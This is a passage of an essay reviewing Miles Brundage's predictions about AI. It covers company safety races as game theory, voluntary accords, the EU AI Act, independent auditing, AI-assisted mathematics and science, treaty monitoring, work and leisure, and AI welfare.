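| Company rushes | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt. The company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or rushes. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* on average and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Being careful is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds.

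If the 3 were a 5, the company would gain by rushing whatever its rival did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Good information about the rival can end a race to the bottom in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with fines. Brundage seems to think poor information is at least part of the problem. He wrote in 2024 that people cut corners because they assume others will and can't tell what the others are doing.

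Companies that try to reassure one another may get into legal trouble. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

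The year's two best-known agreements are not legally binding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

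Such promises could raise *p* in the example if rivals believe them. They leave the payoffs as they were.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

Limits on access can help meet one of Brundage's conditions while making another harder to meet. By choosing the first users of Mythos Preview, Anthropic, a private company, decided which banks and software makers could protect themselves first. Chinese open-weight models spread that kind of power more widely, including to malicious users.

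Brundage said in 2024 that having many developers makes a harmful concentration of power less likely but spreads the limited supply of safety and security experts more thinly. He raised the idea of letting several countries veto large uses of computing power, so that development could be centralized without any one of them controlling it. He added that this might be difficult in practice.

The worst political outcome in Brundage's chapter was a lasting worldwide dictatorship built on automated surveillance. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains how AI might help a government move toward one. Brundage and his colleagues wrote that many authoritarian states could already collect data on most of their citizens, but that making good use of it cost too much. AI could lower the cost by identifying likely opposition leaders or selecting the few video clips a human officer should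 watch.

There is good evidence that this works on a smaller scale. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Language models may extend the method to written records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal to analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other people deemed "high-risk". The request is evidence of interest in such a system, but not of a working one. Better policing in one country also does not bring a worldwide state much closer. But the mechanism Brundage feared exists, and voluntary agreements between AI companies do little to restrain a government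 that wants to use it.

### The European Parliament's own law

The Parliament that commissioned the 2018 study adopted binding rules, the EU's AI Act, in March 2024, and the law entered into force that August. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It puts heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems used in areas like hiring, credit and policing, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Military and national security uses are exempt, so the Act does not include the ban on weapons research that Metzinger had asked for.

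The bans have applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Six days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The earliest of the postponed duties will now begin more than ten years after the Brussels workshop.

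In her foreword to the volume by Bentley and colleagues, Giménez Barbat told legislators not to make laws about problems that do not exist, and blamed an ancestral pessimism for making people see new technology as worse than it is. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, develop a similar worry more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that drastic measures against hypothetical superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. For example, restricting powerful models to a few licensed developers would concentrate power and make society dependent on them. They would rather build defences that work even when attackers have good AI.

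Open-weight models lag only briefly behind closed ones, so a defence that depends on attackers lacking a model may not last long. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against such defences. Their argument is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which produce the evidence that cautious legislators say they want, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour gathering better evidence.

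Waiting to regulate does harm too. The Digital Omnibus also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026. Deepfake pornography had been spreading since late 2017, so victims of an evident problem waited nine years for this rule.

### Brundage's later judgment

Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years. He led its policy research, then advised its executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. When he left in October 2024, he said that the company's limits on what he could publish had become too much and that he wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way. He had also already told the company's leaders much about the gaps he saw.

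Brundage said that no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He left open whether they were on track to be ready in time. He still thought AI's benefits could be enormous, but that they would reach everyone only if governments and companies made the right choices. This was the same conditional optimism as in the chapter, but more urgent, because he now expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years.

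In March 2025, Brundage quarrelled publicly with OpenAI over the history of GPT-2. The company had described its 2019 approach as disproportionately cautious for the model's apparent power. According to TechCrunch, he replied that the gradual release had been entirely consistent with OpenAI's current practice. He also objected to what he saw as a new burden of proof, under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting. His position here is close to the opposite of Giménez Barbat's advice.

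In January 2026, Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded on the idea that AI companies should not assess their own work (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he calls for outside auditors to verify what developers claim about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the case at greater length. Brundage also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile by the American think tank CNAS.

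Brundage does not think governments have caught up. In an April interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he discussed the weaknesses of two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. AVERI wants auditors to examine whole organizations, not just individual models.

METR's review of Anthropic is a good argument for audits. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which nobody could have learned by testing a finished model. Audits might also give companies the information about rivals that a stag hunt requires. Brundage has a stake in the idea, since he runs an institute devoted to promoting it.

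The six companies in the White House accord have now promised to hire such auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they know what to check against.

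## Faster work, better cooperation and freedom from work: the three benefits so far

AI companies started selling their systems without waiting for auditors or standards, so people already have some experience of the benefits Brundage hoped for. Because his chapter in the volume by Bentley and colleagues set no deadlines, we can only judge how far each benefit has come. Faster work has come much further than better cooperation or freedom from work.

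### Task expedition

Brundage notes that a computing unit performs billions of operations per second, while the brain's equivalent performs hundreds, and that anyone with enough chips can run many copies of a program at once. AI could therefore speed up discoveries that people would eventually have made, and it might make others that people never could, because human memory is limited. He sees no clear limits except those of physics, which leave room for faster computers, stronger materials, cheaper energy and perhaps an end to ageing.

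The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's system proved that it need not, because under a smooth outside force, speeds in the equations can grow without limit within a finite time.

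OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company did it. It gave versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, and asked some groups to prove smoothness and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes groups and later shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

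If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but this is roughly the kind of copying Brundage had in mind. It cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that it later traced to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. So AI probably brought forward a discovery that people would have made anyway.

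Unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a new drug has to be tested on living things. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that about 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

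These are the scientists' own estimates. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. Google, which sells AI, led the study, but a company trying to promote its product would be unlikely to emphasize the backlog. A longer list of hypotheses is also partly good news, because scientists can pick the best ones to test.

Brundage and the philosopher John Danaher had discussed "the problem of speed mismatches" in their January 2018 interview for Philosophical Disquisitions. The backlog is a simple example. Suppose a ten-month project consists of five months of reading, calculation and writing and five months of experiments. If AI does the desk work ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half months, and even instant desk work would only reduce that to five.

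Software shows the same pattern in more detail. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes by 40%, and the total gain reached 180% with agents that write code on their own. But the developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, as MIT Sloan reports. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps and no increase in total use. Total use can miss improvements, since a better app may replace a worse one, but that makes it no easier to explain why releases grew so much less than code changes.

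Much of the delay seems to come from people checking the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision after AI agents arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this pattern a general objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people gain from AI only when they build useful products with it and reorganize their work around those products, which takes decades. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Some of the most valuable knowledge also requires experiments on people, which no society should allow to run as fast as software.

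Brundage was writing about what is eventually possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor about how soon it will happen, so both views could be right. They do disagree about whether AI can also speed up the slow stages. So far it has sped up only some of them. The Stanford researcher James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated labs are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that anything with animals is much harder. A trial that has to follow patients for a year will still take a year, even if AI designed the drug.

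### Improved coordination

Agreements between states often run into the same prisoner's dilemma that AI companies may face over safety: everyone would gain from the agreement, and everyone is tempted to break it. Suppose two countries share a fishing ground and agree to limit their catch. One country's yearly profit, in invented millions, is:

| | Neighbour keeps to the limit | Neighbour cheats |
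|---|---:|---:|
| Country keeps to the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Country cheats | 5 | 1 |

Cheating yields more whatever the neighbour does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The neighbour faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

Brundage says failures of this kind happen because cheating is hard to detect and the people who watch for it are unreliable. To make detection easier, he proposes using AI to collect and analyse data from many sources, including small, cheap drones. He mentions arms control, repairing the environment and fighting cybercrime as possible uses.

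Better detection can change the result of the game. Suppose a country caught cheating loses 4. If monitors catch 30% of cheats, a country that cheats alone still makes 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 on average, so cheating is the better choice. If they catch 60%, it makes 2.6, and keeping to the limit is better. That is true even if the neighbour cheats, because cheating would then bring an average loss of 1.4. But somebody has to enforce the penalty, which is often the hard part between states, and AI does not help with that.

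Brundage would deal with unreliable watchers by taking people out of the process. An intelligence officer might misuse private data, but auditors can inspect a program's code to make sure that no human sees the data. He also suggests going further with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it.

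Few real systems use AI to monitor agreements, and one of the best predates the chapter. *NET-VISA* (2013), by Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, describes a system that analyses vibrations picked up by the sensor network for the treaty banning nuclear tests. It missed about 60% fewer seismic events than the automatic system then in use. Even with better detection, the treaty has never entered into force, because some of the necessary countries have not ratified it.

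For *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues used AI to find ships in satellite images. About three quarters of the industrial fishing vessels they found were missing from public tracking systems. Many of those vessels may have been fishing legally, but a government that wants to enforce a catch limit now has a much better idea of where to look.

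AI might also help people reach an agreement in the first place. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups in Britain write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a joint statement and revised it after the participants criticized it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This is encouraging, but the participants didn't have to give anything up or keep a promise afterwards, and those requirements are what make the prisoner's dilemma hard.

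Brundage did not think the monitoring problem was solved either. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that the difficulty of proving compliance without exposing sensitive information "is a major barrier to arms control agreements".

An Apple plan from August 2021 came closest to Brundage's idea of surveillance without human watchers. Apple wanted to compare photos being uploaded to its cloud service with known images of child abuse. Cryptography would have hidden all other photos from Apple's staff, who could have looked at an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers objected that a government could force Apple to search for other pictures, such as political ones. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

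Their objection also applies to Brundage's proposal. Encryption controls who can read the data, but whoever runs the system still chooses what to search for, and encrypted data can be searched for dissidents as well as for arms smugglers. Auditors can catch this only if the government admits them and listens to them. Brundage acknowledges that governments have abused surveillance, and the Chinese purchases of facial recognition after local unrest fit that concern closely.

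In the two working examples, seismic sensors and satellites monitor explosions and ships, so they can support agreements between states without anyone reading citizens' messages. Cybercrime and the clandestine sale of nuclear secrets, which Brundage also wanted to stop, are harder to monitor without invading people's privacy.

### The leisure society

Brundage thinks full automation will probably become possible eventually, because thought and behaviour are physical processes that computers and robots can in principle reproduce. He is much less definite about what would follow. A government might pay everyone a basic income or ban the automation of certain jobs, and some customers might still pay extra for human work. One possibility is a leisure society, in which people spend their time on art, learning, games, children and friends. He calls this potentially very valuable but doesn't say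 it is likely.

Forecasts of freedom from work have been wrong before. Brundage (2015), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, notes that John Maynard Keynes predicted economic growth impressively well in 1930 but wrongly expected working hours to fall greatly. Brundage cites three explanations: people enjoy some of their work, they face pressure to do it, and they always want more.

Keynes expected a 15-hour week to be possible by 2030. According to the economist Alex Tabarrok, interviewed in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now. The current figure is still about 35 hours a week.

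AI has saved workers time, but there is little sign that they get that time off. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues put most of the time they saved back into research. A technology chief at the data company Dun & Bradstreet told Lichtenberg that AI had cut an eight-hour job to two hours, and that he could now get 20 hours' worth of work done. In a survey covered by the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, office workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again.

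Tabarrok uses arithmetic to separate automation from the sharing of its gains. If AI does 40% of the work, 60% of people could work full time while the rest have no job, or everyone could work a three-day week. Total hours are the same either way, but incomes may differ. To earn as much in three days as in five, a worker needs hourly pay to rise by two thirds, and the technology doesn't guarantee that employers will pay that much.

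Recent American figures are not a good sign for sharing. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. The International Business Times reported in December that this put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in November, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

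AI may be a cause of both, but it is unlikely to fully explain the fall in white-collar employment, which began when ChatGPT was only a few months old and could do very little office work unaided. Even in July 2026, a Google study of nearly 15 million conversations found that people mostly used AI as a collaborator and seldom handed over entire jobs, according to Axios' *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* (2026).

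Trials of guaranteed income test a small part of the leisure society. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, describes the largest American trial, in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group received $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum worked one to two hours less a week and spent more time on leisure. So people use some of the extra money to work less, but they don't stop working in large numbers when they know the payments will end. A trial with outside funding also can't show how a country would pay for a guaranteed income. Giving $1,000 a month to some 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the economy.

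Faster growth would make that easier, and Brundage became bolder about growth after the chapter. In October 2024, he thought AI could likely make early retirement at a high standard of living easily achievable within years rather than decades, if governments shared the gains fairly. He also worried that some people would lose work they badly wanted, and that society would stagnate once nobody had to do anything.

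A deeper difficulty with sharing the gains is that full automation would remove workers' bargaining power. Since 1870, employers have needed workers, who could strike, quit or vote for shorter hours. If machines did all the work, people would have to rely on their votes or on the generosity of whoever owned the machines. The leisure society therefore depends unusually heavily on Brundage's condition about concentrated power. Governments could act before that point. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider changes to both the taxation and the ownership of capital.

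The difficulty is smaller if automation stays incomplete. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, the economist Tyler Cowen thinks many jobs will still require humans, and expects more leisure overall without mass unemployment. Workers would keep their jobs and some of their bargaining power, but they would get a shorter working week rather than the freedom from work that Brundage describes.

### The welfare of AI systems

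Some people in the past lived in leisure because slaves did the work. Brundage wants a leisure society without that injustice, so he asks whether the AI systems doing the work could have a welfare that matters. He thinks being made of silicon should not by itself count against them. He suggests that if they turn out to be conscious, developers could try to design them so that they can't suffer.

In 2018, the welfare of AI systems was a question for philosophers. Anthropic began a research programme on it in April 2025, announced in *Exploring model welfare*. That August, the company let two of its Claude models end a conversation as a last resort when a user persisted with abusive or harmful requests. In November, it promised to preserve the trained parameters of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring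 them.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he argues that today's systems show no evidence of consciousness and that developers should avoid making AI that seems conscious, because people will grow attached to it and demand rights for it.

Anthropic's measures require few resources, which is a good reason to take them under uncertainty. But they do much less than Brundage suggested, which was to design systems that can't suffer. To do that, developers would have to know what makes suffering possible, and nobody does. Asking the models is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because human-written text and further training shaped their answers about feelings.
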